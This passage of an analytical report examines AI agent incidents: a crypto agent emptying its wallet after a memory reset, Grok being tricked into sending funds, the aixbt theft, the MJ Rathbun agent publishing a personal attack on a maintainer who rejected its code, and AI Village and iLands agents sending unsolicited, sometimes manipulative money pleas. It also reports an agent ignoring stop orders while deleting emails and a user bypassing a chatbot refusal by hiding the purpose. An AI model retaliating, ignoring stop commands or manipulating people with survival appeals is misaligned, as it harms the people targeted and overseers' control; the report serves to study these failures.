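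Other users had similar problems. In *Invalid 'messages[2].tool_calls[0].id': string too long*, a help request from when the software was still called Clawdbot, a user reports that an identifier had 83 characters when the limit was 40, and that the agent then answered every message with the error. SynapseAI, a database of software faults, quotes an OpenClaw bug report in which malformed tool identifiers permanently stopped sessions from loading. These faults involved identifiers rather than names, so they make Pash's story more plausible but don't confirm it.

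Pash first tried OpenClaw's /compact command, which shortens a conversation by having the model summarise it. The command needed a successful call to the model, so it failed too. He then started a new session with an empty conversation and told the agent to catch up by reading its old exchanges. It found its library, its X account and its practice of sending money to beggars and ridiculing them. Pash writes that within minutes it was "indistinguishable" from the version that had crashed. He apologised for the interruption and told it to go on amusing itself.

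He was judging the agent by its voice and habits, which were the easiest things to recover because SOUL.md contained the persona and the old exchanges had many examples to copy. An agent can sound exactly as it did before even if it has lost an important fact about its wallet.

A user called Treasure David then told the agent that his uncle had caught tetanus from "a lobster like you" and that he needed 4 SOL, about $320, for the treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR, then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent all of it.

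The agent should have sent only the tokens it had just bought, but it sent the wallet's entire token balance. The two amounts would have been equal only if the wallet had held none of the tokens beforehand. Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, gives the exact amount sent as 52,439,283 tokens. HodlFM values them at $441,788, or about $0.0084 each. At that price, $300 would have bought around 36,000 tokens, so the agent went ahead with a transfer nearly 1,500 times larger than it should have expected.

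Pash blames the loss on the 200-character limit, which did trigger it, but the agent could have avoided the mistake without remembering anything. It could have looked up its balance on the public blockchain before buying, or checked whether $300 would buy 52 million tokens at the current price. Pash comes close to saying this when he lists checking a balance before and after a transaction among the habits that protect people who build agents.

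### OpenClaw's memory and the save that never ran

OpenClaw's *Memory*, a page of the software's documentation, explains that the model only "remembers" what the software writes to disk. Pash describes three layers:

- The conversation context is the running exchange of messages, tool requests and results that the model reads when it writes a reply.
- The workspace files, such as SOUL.md and the long-term notes in MEMORY.md, go into the model's instructions at the start of every session.
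- A search index lets the agent look up its own notes by meaning as well as by filename.

The new session loaded the workspace files as usual, and the search index still worked. But the index had no record that the agent owned 52 million tokens. The agent had seen the balance in the conversation when it checked its wallet, and had never written it down.

VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by one of the software's maintainers, describes four layers of memory and distinguishes the context that the model reads from the transcript, a file on disk that records the conversation. This distinction helps clear up a puzzle in Pash's account. He writes that knowledge of the holding existed only in the dead session, "and nowhere else", but also that the agent read that session's transcripts after the reset. Unless the agent read only part of them, it should have come across the earlier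 balance checks. So the balance was probably still on disk, and the agent recovered its routine from the file without also picking out the balance it needed to follow that routine safely.

OpenClaw does have a procedure for saving such facts. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation approaches the limit, the software replaces the older messages with a summary. Just before that, it runs a "memory flush", a hidden turn that prompts the model to write anything important to a file. VelvetShark gives the trigger point as the context size minus a reserve and a small margin. With the default settings and a context of 200,000 model tokens, the flush runs at 200,000 − 20,000 − 4,000 = 176,000 tokens.

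Lobstar Wilde's session never reached the length that triggers the flush, because a malformed message stopped it first. By the time Pash noticed, a flush was impossible because it needs a working call to the model. The flush also doesn't run on heartbeat turns, according to OpenClaw's current documentation. If that was already true in February, an agent that did much of its work on heartbeats would have had fewer chances to save its notes.

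A flush might not have prevented the loss. The model decides what to write down, and Pash thinks the holding "didn't seem like the kind of thing you write down". A saved balance also goes out of date with the next trade. A note saying "about 52 million of these tokens were a gift, don't send them" would have helped, but an agent that thought to write this might also have checked its balance before sending any.

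VelvetShark describes another OpenClaw failure, in which the summary itself left out a key instruction. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. Her inbox was so large that it filled the context, and the summary omitted the instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails and ignored her orders to stop. This hardly seems like a misunderstanding of her wishes, since the instruction was no longer in the text the model was reading.

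VelvetShark concludes that prompts "aren't enforcement" and that operators need limits in the software itself. Chloe reports that some developers are working on wallets that let an agent make small payments alone but require a second signature or a delay for large ones. A cap of $1,000 per transfer would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift even if the agent's memory and judgement were no better. Pash was an experienced engineer who knew how OpenClaw stored information, but he restarted the agent with full access to the wallet. SolanaFloor reports that he later advised developers to shape agents' personalities and motivations rather than tell them what not to do. That may make an agent more entertaining, but Lobstar Wilde still would not have known how many tokens it had bought.

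### A decimal error or a publicity stunt

On the day of the transfer, before Pash published his retrospective, an X user called Branch proposed that the agent had put the decimal point in the wrong place. Blockchains store token amounts as whole numbers, and software has to divide by a power of ten to get the amount people see. Branch argued that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and sent 52.439 million after mixing up one token with six decimal places and another with nine. That would produce an error of exactly 1,000. (Branch's post, which HodlFM reproduces, gives the nine-decimal token as the dollar-linked USDC. On Solana, USDC has six and it is SOL that has nine.)

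Branch got 52,439 by dividing 52,439,283 by 1,000, so the digits were bound to match. The only independent evidence is that a thousandth of the gift was worth roughly what Treasure David had asked for. HodlFM reports that LOBSTAR rose from $0.0038 to around $0.011. Over that range, 52,439 tokens would have been worth about $200 to $580, which is consistent with the $320 request.

The decimal theory also doesn't explain why the agent sent its entire holding. If it had multiplied the right amount by 1,000, the result would have equalled the wallet's balance only by coincidence. Pash's explanation accounts for the match, because in his version the agent sent the balance it saw.

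Both errors may have occurred. If the agent misread its balance as 52,439 tokens, that would have looked like a plausible amount to buy for $300, which would explain why it didn't question the number. Chloe lists both errors as causes but gives no evidence that both occurred. The agent's logs from that minute would probably show which did.

Other people suspected that Pash had staged the whole thing. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story*, reported this speculation the next morning, along with a 32% rise in the token's price. MEXC, a crypto exchange, carried an article describing a debate over whether the gift was a genuine error or a marketing move. The suspicion had three grounds:

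- Publicity was valuable to the agent's wallet, which earned a fee on every trade.
- The recipient was not obviously poor. HodlFM reports that his address held around $50,000 before the gift, and according to TokenPost he moved the proceeds to another address that already held significant funds.
- The plot resembles "The Model Millionaire", the Oscar Wilde story to which the agent's name refers, in which a man gives a coin to a beggar who turns out to be a rich baron.

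None of this is strong evidence. Many crypto traders have more than one address, and a person with $50,000 might well send a joke request to a bot known for handing out money. The name came before the gift and may have encouraged the agent to give money to beggars. HodlFM found no public confirmation of a stunt.

Still, the size of the apparent loss doesn't rule out a publicity stunt. The tokens had cost Pash nothing, and the recipient got only about $40,000 for them because there were too few buyers for such a large sale. As a stunt, the gift would have been cheap for the attention it got. A payment from the recipient back to Pash would be much better evidence of one, but none of these reports mentions such a payment. An accident is more likely, partly because Pash's account is specific, matches faults that other users had reported, and makes him look careless.

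### The insult was not a malfunction

The agent sent the tokens with the message "If he died tomorrow I would laugh. Please send updates." Much of the coverage treated the insult and the lost fortune as one breakdown. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, attributes the loss to the agent misinterpreting a plea for a small donation. Chloe writes that the agent could not tell a joke from a legitimate request, and uses the case to warn about social engineering, or tricking someone into handing over money or access.

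Neither explanation fits Pash's account. Judging by its reply, the agent doesn't seem to have been taken in by a sad story. It routinely paid beggars and mocked them, so it was willing to give this one $300 whether or not the uncle existed, but it got the amount wrong.

The insult and the size of the gift were separate problems, and fixing one would have left the other in place. If the agent had checked its balance first, it would have sent Treasure David about $300 and the same insult. If Pash had given it a kind persona, it might have sent a get-well message instead, but the same memory failure could still have emptied the wallet.

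The insult broke an ordinary norm against ridiculing someone who says a relative is seriously ill. The model probably knew this norm, since the line is funny, to those who find it funny, only because it is so obviously the wrong thing to write. Pash doesn't say that he ordered the agent to mock people, and he presents the habit as the agent's own invention. But he had told it to do whatever it wanted, enjoyed watching the habit develop, and encouraged the agent to carry on after the reset, so by then the mockery was his choice too. One reader commented under the retrospective that they would have asked their own agent to learn about suffering and donate to worthy causes, which Lobstar Wilde could presumably have done with the tools it had.

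Pash could reasonably defend the exchange with Treasure David by saying that nobody was hurt. People chose to beg in public from an account known for insulting beggars, and they got money for it. Treasure David's plea was almost certainly a joke, and it brought in a lot of money. The defence works less well for the account's general habit of insulting people who beg, because Pash describes no check on whether a person was in need. Someone who really had a sick uncle would have had to accept ridicule in front of thousands of people to get a few hundred dollars.

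### How the mistake refilled the wallet

When people began tagging Pash about the transfer, he suspected that someone had hacked or tricked the agent, and he asked it what had happened. The agent then posted that it had tried to send a beggar "four dollars" but had given away everything, and that "this is the hardest I have ever laughed". The post misstated the amount, since the request had been for 4 SOL.

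The post got a thousand likes within twenty minutes and eventually 600,000 impressions. People who came to laugh at the agent also traded its coin, and each trade paid a fee into the agent's wallet. Pash writes that the coin's market capitalisation was back above its earlier level within an hour. By the end of the weekend, he says, the wallet held over $300,000, up from the $50,000 it had started with three days before.

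His figure is plausible. SolanaFloor reports about $42 million of trading in LOBSTAR within 24 hours, and a 0.6% fee on that would be roughly $250,000. The fees came from people trading the coin, and the gift stayed with Treasure David, although Pash describes the fees as the lost money "returning".

This income meant that public disapproval rewarded the agent instead of penalising it. Pash writes that people called it an idiot and every insult generated trading volume, which added money to its wallet. He doesn't claim that the agent planned this or changed its behaviour to encourage it. But an operator watching the balance would have had little financial reason to make the agent kinder or more careful. Another reader complained under his post that he was creating "yet-another-playbook" for crypto scams.

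The agent spent the rest of the day paying people to do things outdoors. A man in Washington sat at the Lincoln Memorial for thirty minutes without his phone, a woman in Málaga asked a stranger on a beach what she was waiting for, and a man in Utah climbed an unnamed peak in the snow and wrote a letter about what he imagined was on the other side. The agent paid each of them about $500, in LOBSTAR according to ForkLog and SolanaFloor. It checked submissions more carefully than it had checked its own balance, and disqualified three people who had sent AI-generated images or pictures from Google.

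These payments seem to have gone through in the right amounts, but they are poor evidence that the agent had learned to check. It had given away all its LOBSTAR, so if it bought tokens for a payment, its balance afterwards would have been close to the amount bought, and even the faulty method would have given the right answer. A fair test would have required another large holding in the wallet, and perhaps another reset.

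Coverage of Lobstar Wilde seems to have stopped within days. Chloe's article of 27 February 2026 is among the last detailed reports. It is unclear whether Pash kept the agent running, what happened to the $300,000, or whether he ever set a limit on the agent's transfers.

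## Case reports: Grok's token, the aixbt theft and an agent that attacked a programmer

Lobstar Wilde's story is hard to judge because a flippant persona, a crash and a wallet without limits all contributed. Three shorter cases have simpler causes. In March 2025 a bot issued a memecoin because it treated a chatbot's suggestion as an order, and later that month an intruder took about $100,000 from an agent called aixbt. In February 2026 an agent known as MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. We can learn much about an agent's judgement only from the attack, and even there the operator played a large part.

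### Grok and the DebtReliefBot token

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who tag it in posts on X. On 7 March 2025 a user called domin asked it to suggest a name and ticker for a token that another bot, Bankr, could issue. Grok proposed the name DebtReliefBot and the ticker DRB. ForkLog quotes its explanation that the names were "short, memorable, and reflect the bot's financial focus".

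When someone tags Bankr on X with a name and a ticker, it uses Clanker to create a token. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) links to both Grok's suggestion and Bankr's reply. Each X post's ID includes the time it was posted, and these two IDs show that Bankr replied 76 seconds later, so it is unlikely that anyone at xAI reviewed the suggestion before Bankr acted on it.

Bankr apparently registered Grok as the token's creator, although Peaster writes that the user deployed it. Bankr's founder, who goes by Deployer, explained in a post that BlockTempo reproduces that trading fees go to the wallet of a token's creator, and that this token's fees had gone to Grok's wallet.

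The developers' fix also suggests that Bankr was acting on Grok's replies. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) reports that the two bots' exchanges had produced 17 tokens by 13 March, and that the developers then set Bankr to ignore Grok. Ignoring Grok would have done little good if users had been giving Bankr the instructions themselves.

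So Grok decided very little. It suggested a name when asked, but didn't decide to create a token. A more cautious chatbot might have asked what the token was for, or stopped suggesting names once the first few coins were trading. But nothing in these reports indicates that Grok knew its replies were creating anything. Domin set up the exchange, and Bankr's developers had built software that didn't distinguish suggestions from instructions.

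Promoters preferred a different version, which advertised the coin better. In the newsletter post *Grok’s Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, mleejr wrote that Grok had "deployed its own token" within hours of getting its official X account. According to Coinlive's *Bankrbot blocks Grok after it accidentally launches 17 memecoins*, DRB's market capitalisation peaked at over $40 million and then settled at around $18 million, so some people who bought near the top probably lost money.

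### What became of Grok's wallet

Grok got its wallet by accident. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* explains that when an X account interacts with Bankr, Bankr generates a wallet and links it to the account's login. The account holder can then order payments by posting. This is convenient for a human, but Grok replies to strangers all day, so anyone who could get it to post the right reply might be able to move its money.

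Someone did so on the first day. Deployer posted on 7 March that Grok had been "swindled" out of its early fees, because a user had tricked it into sending them away. New fees soon replaced them. BlockTempo counted more than $182,600, some of it in DRB and other memecoins, and ChainCatcher put the total at over $500,000 by the middle of the month. A few weeks later mleejr said the wallet had earned nearly a million dollars. As with Truth Terminal's wallet, these figures are partly paper values.

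Deployer justified ignoring Grok by saying that the chatbot "was not designed to responsibly manage its own wallet". This was true, but Bankr had given Grok the wallet.

The block evidently had a gap or didn't last. MEXC carried a report of a later theft, in which a user tricked Grok and Bankr into sending DRB out of Grok's wallet and quickly sold all of it. The token's price crashed and then recovered. The money eventually came back to the wallet as ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and USDC. None of these reports mentions xAI using the funds, although whoever controls Grok's X account could presumably claim them.

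The two thefts are probably not good evidence that Grok has poor judgement. Grok was likely just producing text, as it does for everyone, without understanding that a company other than its maker treated its posts as payment orders.

### The theft from aixbt

The agent aixbt posts commentary on crypto markets from a widely followed X account. Its developers launched it on the Virtuals platform in late 2024, and holders of its token, AIXBT, can use a terminal with its market analysis. On 18 March 2025 it lost about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* puts the loss at 55.5 ether, or $106,200.

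0rxbt, the account's pseudonymous maintainer, said an outsider had got into the dashboard that controls the agent and used it to make the agent send the money. The money came from a "simulation wallet" that held real ether. The team paused the dashboard and moved its keys.

0rxbt said the same loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", although Marino and Juels describe it as a command injection attack, which could suggest that someone slipped instructions into text the agent was reading. The difference affects how much blame the agent deserves. Every useful agent has some channel whose instructions it follows. An agent that sends money because of a stranger's public reply has trusted someone it should have doubted. But instructions sent through the operator's own dashboard look like the operator's, and the agent may have no way to tell them apart.

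A bank clerk who gets a transfer order from the manager's account is in a similar position. A careful clerk might phone the manager before sending $100,000, and a careful agent might also ask for confirmation, but banks don't rely on clerks being suspicious. As with Lobstar Wilde's gift, requiring a second signature for large payments could have stopped the transfer regardless of the agent's judgement. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) attributes the harm to misuse of the system, which seems right.

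This conclusion depends heavily on 0rxbt, who had a reason to prefer it. A product that sells market judgement suffers less from a stolen login than from an agent that strangers can persuade to give away its money. The Block was less certain, writing that the loss appeared to be "either a scam or an exploit". If a public message alone had triggered the transfer, the case would be much more like the thefts from Grok's wallet.

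### MJ Rathbun and the refused code

Matplotlib is free software for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month, and volunteers called maintainers review every proposed change. On 10 February 2026 an OpenClaw agent that called itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change on GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code, using an account named crabby-rathbun. The change would replace a function with a faster equivalent in three places. In the agent's own test, this cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

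Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project was struggling with a surge of poor AI-written code and required a human who understood each change. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh says that describing the problem took him longer than fixing it would have, but he wanted a new programmer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

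The agent published an attack on him within about 30 to 40 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki. The post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", ran to about 1,100 words. The agent had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and found similar speed improvements, which it presented as evidence of hypocrisy. It also claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says that it presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post under the closed request and added "Judge the code, not the coder."

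The agent described these events in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). One section is headed "Counterattack", and a comment above the commands it used to look up Shambaugh's record reads "Research the target". Its lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent soon published an apology admitting that it had "crossed a line" (Hoodline, 2026), but it left the attack online.

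### The persona file and the operator's instructions

According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. Shambaugh published the operator's statement along with the agent's persona file.

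The file first describes the agent as important and "a scientific programming God!" It instructs the agent to have strong opinions, call things out, swear when appropriate and support free speech. Under "Don't stand down", it tells the agent not to let humans or other AIs "bully or intimidate" it. The section "The Only Real Rule" forbids only being an "asshole" and leaking private material, and allows everything else.

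Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It doesn't tell the agent to be malicious, and it uses none of the elaborate tricks people usually use to get models to misbehave. But it also has nothing like the rule in OpenClaw's current default persona about checking before taking public actions that nobody asked for.

The operator's other instructions made this worse. They told the agent to blog often and document its dealings on GitHub, so publishing something about the refusal was part of its job. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator was telling it to stop doing roughly what a cautious agent should do, which is to report such comments and wait for guidance.

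It is unclear who wrote the combative lines. The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and the free speech line were added. The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on and may have picked up some of its attitude there. But the free speech line misspells "amendment", which language models rarely do, so a person probably typed at least that one.

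Still, the agent broke its only real rule, on any ordinary reading of it. It might have classed the refusal as bullying, and then the instruction not to stand down would have applied. But that would be a serious misjudgement, since Shambaugh had turned down some code and given a reason. Under Matplotlib's contributor guide, people should not submit raw AI output, and maintainers can ban automated accounts. The agent's persona file included an instruction to read the documentation before asking for help, but in its account of the dispute the agent didn't mention the policy and treated the refusal as discrimination.

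The apology is weaker evidence that the agent learned anything. After the agent reported the negative reactions, the operator told it "you should act more professional", so the apology may have been a response to that message, to the public criticism, or to both. The agent didn't attack anyone else, but it kept submitting code to other projects.

### Did the operator order the attack?

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat.

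Shambaugh's best evidence is the account's activity record. He found that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack came eight hours in. One person could hardly have kept that up, so software was almost certainly running the account. But the record covers only what the agent did on GitHub, so it would not show a one-line message from the operator. Daniel Feenberg objected similarly in a comment under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. The operator did supply a persona file, but it is difficult to verify because the operator is anonymous.

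Another reader, Évelyne, thought the attack differed too much in tone from the rest of the agent's blog, and suspected that the operator was role-playing through the agent. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack, which is suspicious. But an operator who wanted to cause trouble would probably not have let the agent apologise so soon. Shambaugh's estimate of 75% seems reasonable, though he reached it by weighing clues rather than by calculation.

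He also argues that the answer matters less than people think, because easily produced, personalised harassment is dangerous whether an operator orders it or an agent starts it. He is right about the danger to potential targets. But the answer matters a great deal for deciding whether agents have poor judgement, because if the operator requested the attack, the agent's main failing was that it didn't refuse.

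Nobody can say which model produced the attack, because the operator switched between several models from different companies so that no single company would see everything the agent did. It might have been one of the best models of early 2026 or a much weaker one.

### How readers reacted

Most people who reacted to the exchange on GitHub sided with Shambaugh. The agent's comment linking to its attack received 7 thumbs up, 245 thumbs down and 59 laughing faces. The programmer Willison (2026) called Shambaugh's work of sorting through contributions a "thankless task".

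The agent got more support outside GitHub. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online took its side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. He wasn't counting systematically, and programmers on GitHub are more likely than most people to sympathise with a maintainer. Still, the difference is plausible, because the blog left out the reasons for the refusal. One of the agent's defenders asked why anyone would leave a 36% improvement unused while waiting for a beginner. The improvement was about seven millionths of a second in the agent's test, and the maintainers had doubts about even that.

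Some readers questioned whether the attack was remarkable. Shambaugh had written that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to produce something like it through their websites. A commenter called Velveteen then gave ChatGPT a prompt that concealed the purpose, and got an essay that called a ban on AI contributions "Insecurity Masquerading as Policy". Another commenter objected that the safeguards are meant to stop models from looking for damaging information about a particular person, which ChatGPT had not done here. The objection is sound, but the experiment suggests that the accusation of insecurity was a stock argument that needn't have come from the agent's persona.

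The news site Ars Technica then added to the damage by publishing an article about the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never said, which its reporter's AI tool had made up. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* covered the withdrawal. Shambaugh was fairly forgiving, since the reporter apologised under his own name and readers knew whom to blame. Rathbun's operator, by contrast, stayed anonymous. *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun* criticised the operator's statement for amounting to "it wasn't me" rather than an apology.

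Someone also created a crypto token called RATHBUN within an hour or two of the story spreading on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. This gave the operator a possible financial motive, but Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists were more likely to have created the token. Strangers had created LOBSTAR without Pash's help. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive.

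| Case | Who decided | Norm broken | Who was harmed | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and DRB, March 2025 | A user asked for a name, and Bankr's software issued the token | Don't treat a casual suggestion as an order to issue a financial product | Probably late buyers of DRB | Good for the public posts, thinner for the wallet's later history |
| aixbt, March 2025 | An intruder | Don't steal | The owners of the wallet | Good for the loss, but the cause rests mainly on 0rxbt's word |
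| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | Probably the agent, after its operator told it to respond without asking | Don't attack a volunteer personally for refusing your work | Scott Shambaugh | Very good for what the agent published, weak for what the operator told it |

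## Observation: agents that emailed strangers for money or attention

MJ Rathbun wrote one post about one man, and most people who read the exchange on GitHub could see that the agent was in the wrong. Since late 2025, other agents have annoyed far more people with emails that are mostly polite and usually identified as coming from an AI. The best-documented senders are agents from AI Village, a public experiment, and iLands, a commercial platform whose agents need money to keep running.

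### AI Village and the thank-you to Rob Pike

The non-profit Sage started AI Village in April 2025. It gave four agents a computer each and a shared group chat, and told them to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They raised about $2,000 in the first season, according to *My pitch for the AI Village*, an essay by a donor. Anyone could watch the agents work online, so the total is weak evidence of how much they would have raised from people who had never heard of the project. Kozobarich (2026) reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the experiment has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, and calls it closer to a "field site" than a controlled experiment.

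The agents have email accounts, which they were using heavily by autumn 2025. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, quotes the organisers' report that four Claude models sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails presumably never reached anyone.

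On 25 December the organisers set the goal "Do random acts of kindness." Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. It chose Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. It found his email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's address. Its message listed Pike's achievements and thanked him for showing that the best solutions remove complexity.

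Willison recovered the agent's log from the project's website. The agent needed several sessions to fill in the form. It then confirmed that it had clicked Send, that Gmail had displayed "Message sent", and that its sent folder had gone from 58 emails to 59. In the log entries Willison published, the agent never considers whether Pike would like to hear from it.

Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who created other well-known programming languages, had received similar emails that morning. Rich Hickey, the creator of Clojure, mocked an email signed by Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Thanks AI!*. AI Village later wrote in a summary that the agents took the goal to mean "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers" (quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*).

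Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied to Willison that the organisers had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email. He conceded that they should probably have done this earlier, when the agents began emailing organisations during a goal about reducing poverty. He also thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. That is probably true of a six-paragraph note, but Pike objected to the environmental and social costs of AI and to machines thanking him, and he would have objected even if the email had taken two seconds to read.

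Willison argued that the organisers were wrong to let agents email strangers without human review, however accurate the emails were. He accepted that an instruction was a reasonable fix, because an agent with free use of a browser could open another email account if the organisers took away the first.

This case is better evidence of poor judgement by agents than most of the earlier ones, because nobody gave the agents a rude persona, no coin rose in value when they misbehaved, and their goal didn't mention email. GPT-5.2, from a different company, also sent a thank-you note to an educational non-profit. It titled the note "no reply needed", so it seems to have had some idea that an email can be a burden. The agents share a group chat, though, and may have copied one another. The organisers had also foreseen the problem and had not intervened. After the new instruction, the agents started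 asking for consent and built a prototype where people could opt in, which suggests they could follow the norm once somebody stated it.

### How iLands makes its agents look for money

On iLands, a platform from PawLogic, people create agents with names, personalities and long-term memory. The agents spend much of their time posting to one another, but they can also act outside the platform. Kgomo notes in *When the Senders Are Machines* that, according to the iLands documentation, agents can have their own email addresses, research the public web and contact people if their permissions allow it.

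Each agent has a budget in what iLands calls tokens, which are distinct from crypto tokens and model tokens. Kaixin Tang, the founder, described them as "basically metabolism" in a statement that the journalist Ernie Smith posted on the social network Mastodon while complaining about the emails (Smith, 2026). Thinking, replying and creating use up the budget, at roughly 1,000 tokens per dollar of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and use about 230 a day on average. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover.

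At that rate, a new agent lasts between 13 and 43 days without new income. A single $25 job would pay for another 109 days, which gives an agent with an email account a reason to look for one. But thousands of agents have the same incentive. In September, Tang put the population at over 27,000. At 23 cents a day each, they spend about $6,200 a day in total, and covering that with outside income would take about 250 jobs at $25 every day.

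The agents weren't paying their own running costs. Tang said the company covered much of the cost, and owners can top up their agents. Only 173 agents, well under 1%, were in Deep Rest at the time. So when an agent warned that it would soon have to stop, it left out that its owner could keep it going for 23 cents a day and that stopping wasn't permanent.

Agents elsewhere have faced similar pressure. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces an email from an agent whose operator had given it a crypto wallet with $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Nothing in the email connects it with iLands.

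### What arrived in people's inboxes

The early emails were quite good. At the end of August two agents wrote to the founder of DB Pro, a small software company, after finding the company in an online thread with more than a thousand comments. One, from iLands, offered competitor research and showed that it had read his website. On 8 September an agent called Christopher gave Kgomo specific criticism of a publishing tool, offered to expand the criticism into a memo, and added that "no is a complete answer".

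By then other people were getting several such emails a day. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith describes receiving more than a dozen in three days, mostly offering research for around $25. The first came from "Leo Ashford", an agent that corrected a myth on his website's error page and then tried to sell him more corrections. Smith, a freelancer, resented that software was trying to sell him the kind of work he does for a living.

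In many emails, the agents emphasised their need. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that agents with human names sent to the news site Futurism over six weeks. One agent, called Yun, had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 from outside the platform. It said its budget "drains with every action", which made looking for work "a survival mechanic". Its profile picture appeared to show a preteen child. The article doesn't establish who picked the picture, which matters because an owner who gave a begging agent a child's face would have behaved worse than the agent.

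Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness and welfare, received about 40 emails from AI agents in a week, some within half an hour of each other. He told Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, that nearly all of them mentioned his research and most asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work. Cameron Berg, an AI alignment researcher, got one suggesting it was an open question in his own field whether a welfare researcher would pay an agent for honest work. He called it the first manipulative email he had received from an AI.

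By December the agents were mostly writing about their own failures. In *Viral AI Agents Are Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are at Making Money*, Koebler (2026) lists some of the hundreds of pitches he had kept. One agent asked for $600 for a story about covering a news beat for 78 days and earning nothing. Another asked for $300 to describe failing to open an account on Reddit, Bluesky or Mastodon. A third said it had 601 tokens left, which is about 60 cents, or enough for two and a half days at the average rate.

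Some agents used X as well as email. In August the company said on X that over 700 agents had accounts there, according to Tangermann. By 23 October, 5,210 of 77,508 active agents had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X, according to the iLands home page.

### Zero dollars, with exceptions

In Koebler's emails, several agents reported having no income. One had sold a single item, to the person who created it, and another wrote that every token it had received came from its owner. Nobody has audited these claims, and an agent selling an article about being poor has a reason to exaggerate its poverty. But the claims are consistent with each other and unsurprising, since an editor who wants AI-written text can get it from a chatbot for almost nothing.

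The company's home page features twenty agents from the other end of the distribution. One licensed two songs for $100, another won a $105 contract to improve a business's local visibility, two earned $25 each, and a fifth sold a Dungeons & Dragons adventure for $20. The total is $275, about enough to run the September population for an hour. A few others earned unstated amounts, and the page doesn't name most of the buyers.

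Two of the featured agents got their start by writing to philosophers. Pip emailed Henry Shevlin looking for work, and in the page's admiring account, "one careful email" led to a paid commission and a public debate. Zack Addy wrote to Toby Ord, who shared the letter. Addy became the earliest agent with verified earnings in dollars. Both cases suggest that cold emails from an AI can be welcome when they are rare and well aimed. The novelty probably helped too, but it won't help once thousands of agents have sent similar emails.

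### Tang's replies and the restarted agents

Tang publicly apologised to Sebo. He said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails, but that the burden on recipients was just as real. He told Berg that neither iLands nor any human had specified who should get the email or how to frame it. The company added an unsubscribe link in mid-September and said it was looking at rate limits, stop-contact controls and ways to prevent several agents from approaching the same person.

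PawLogic had made a similar point about autonomy more enthusiastically when advertising the product. Its press release *iLands launches* describes agents spending their own tokens on virtual candles for an agent that had run out of tokens, and states that nobody scripted this.

Tang's denial may well be accurate. An agent with an email account, a shrinking budget and a search engine that lists Jeff Sebo among the people interested in AI welfare does not need to be told to email him. But the company designed the budget, provided the accounts and promoted the agents whose cold emails had worked, so the emails were predictable.

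In December, after Koebler asked the company for information, Tang looked up the platform's dealings with him and restarted agents that had run out of money. A spokesperson then talked to agents that had emailed Koebler, to "give agents a chance to describe their own experiences". Koebler calls the restarts highly unusual and says they raise questions about who can control the agents.

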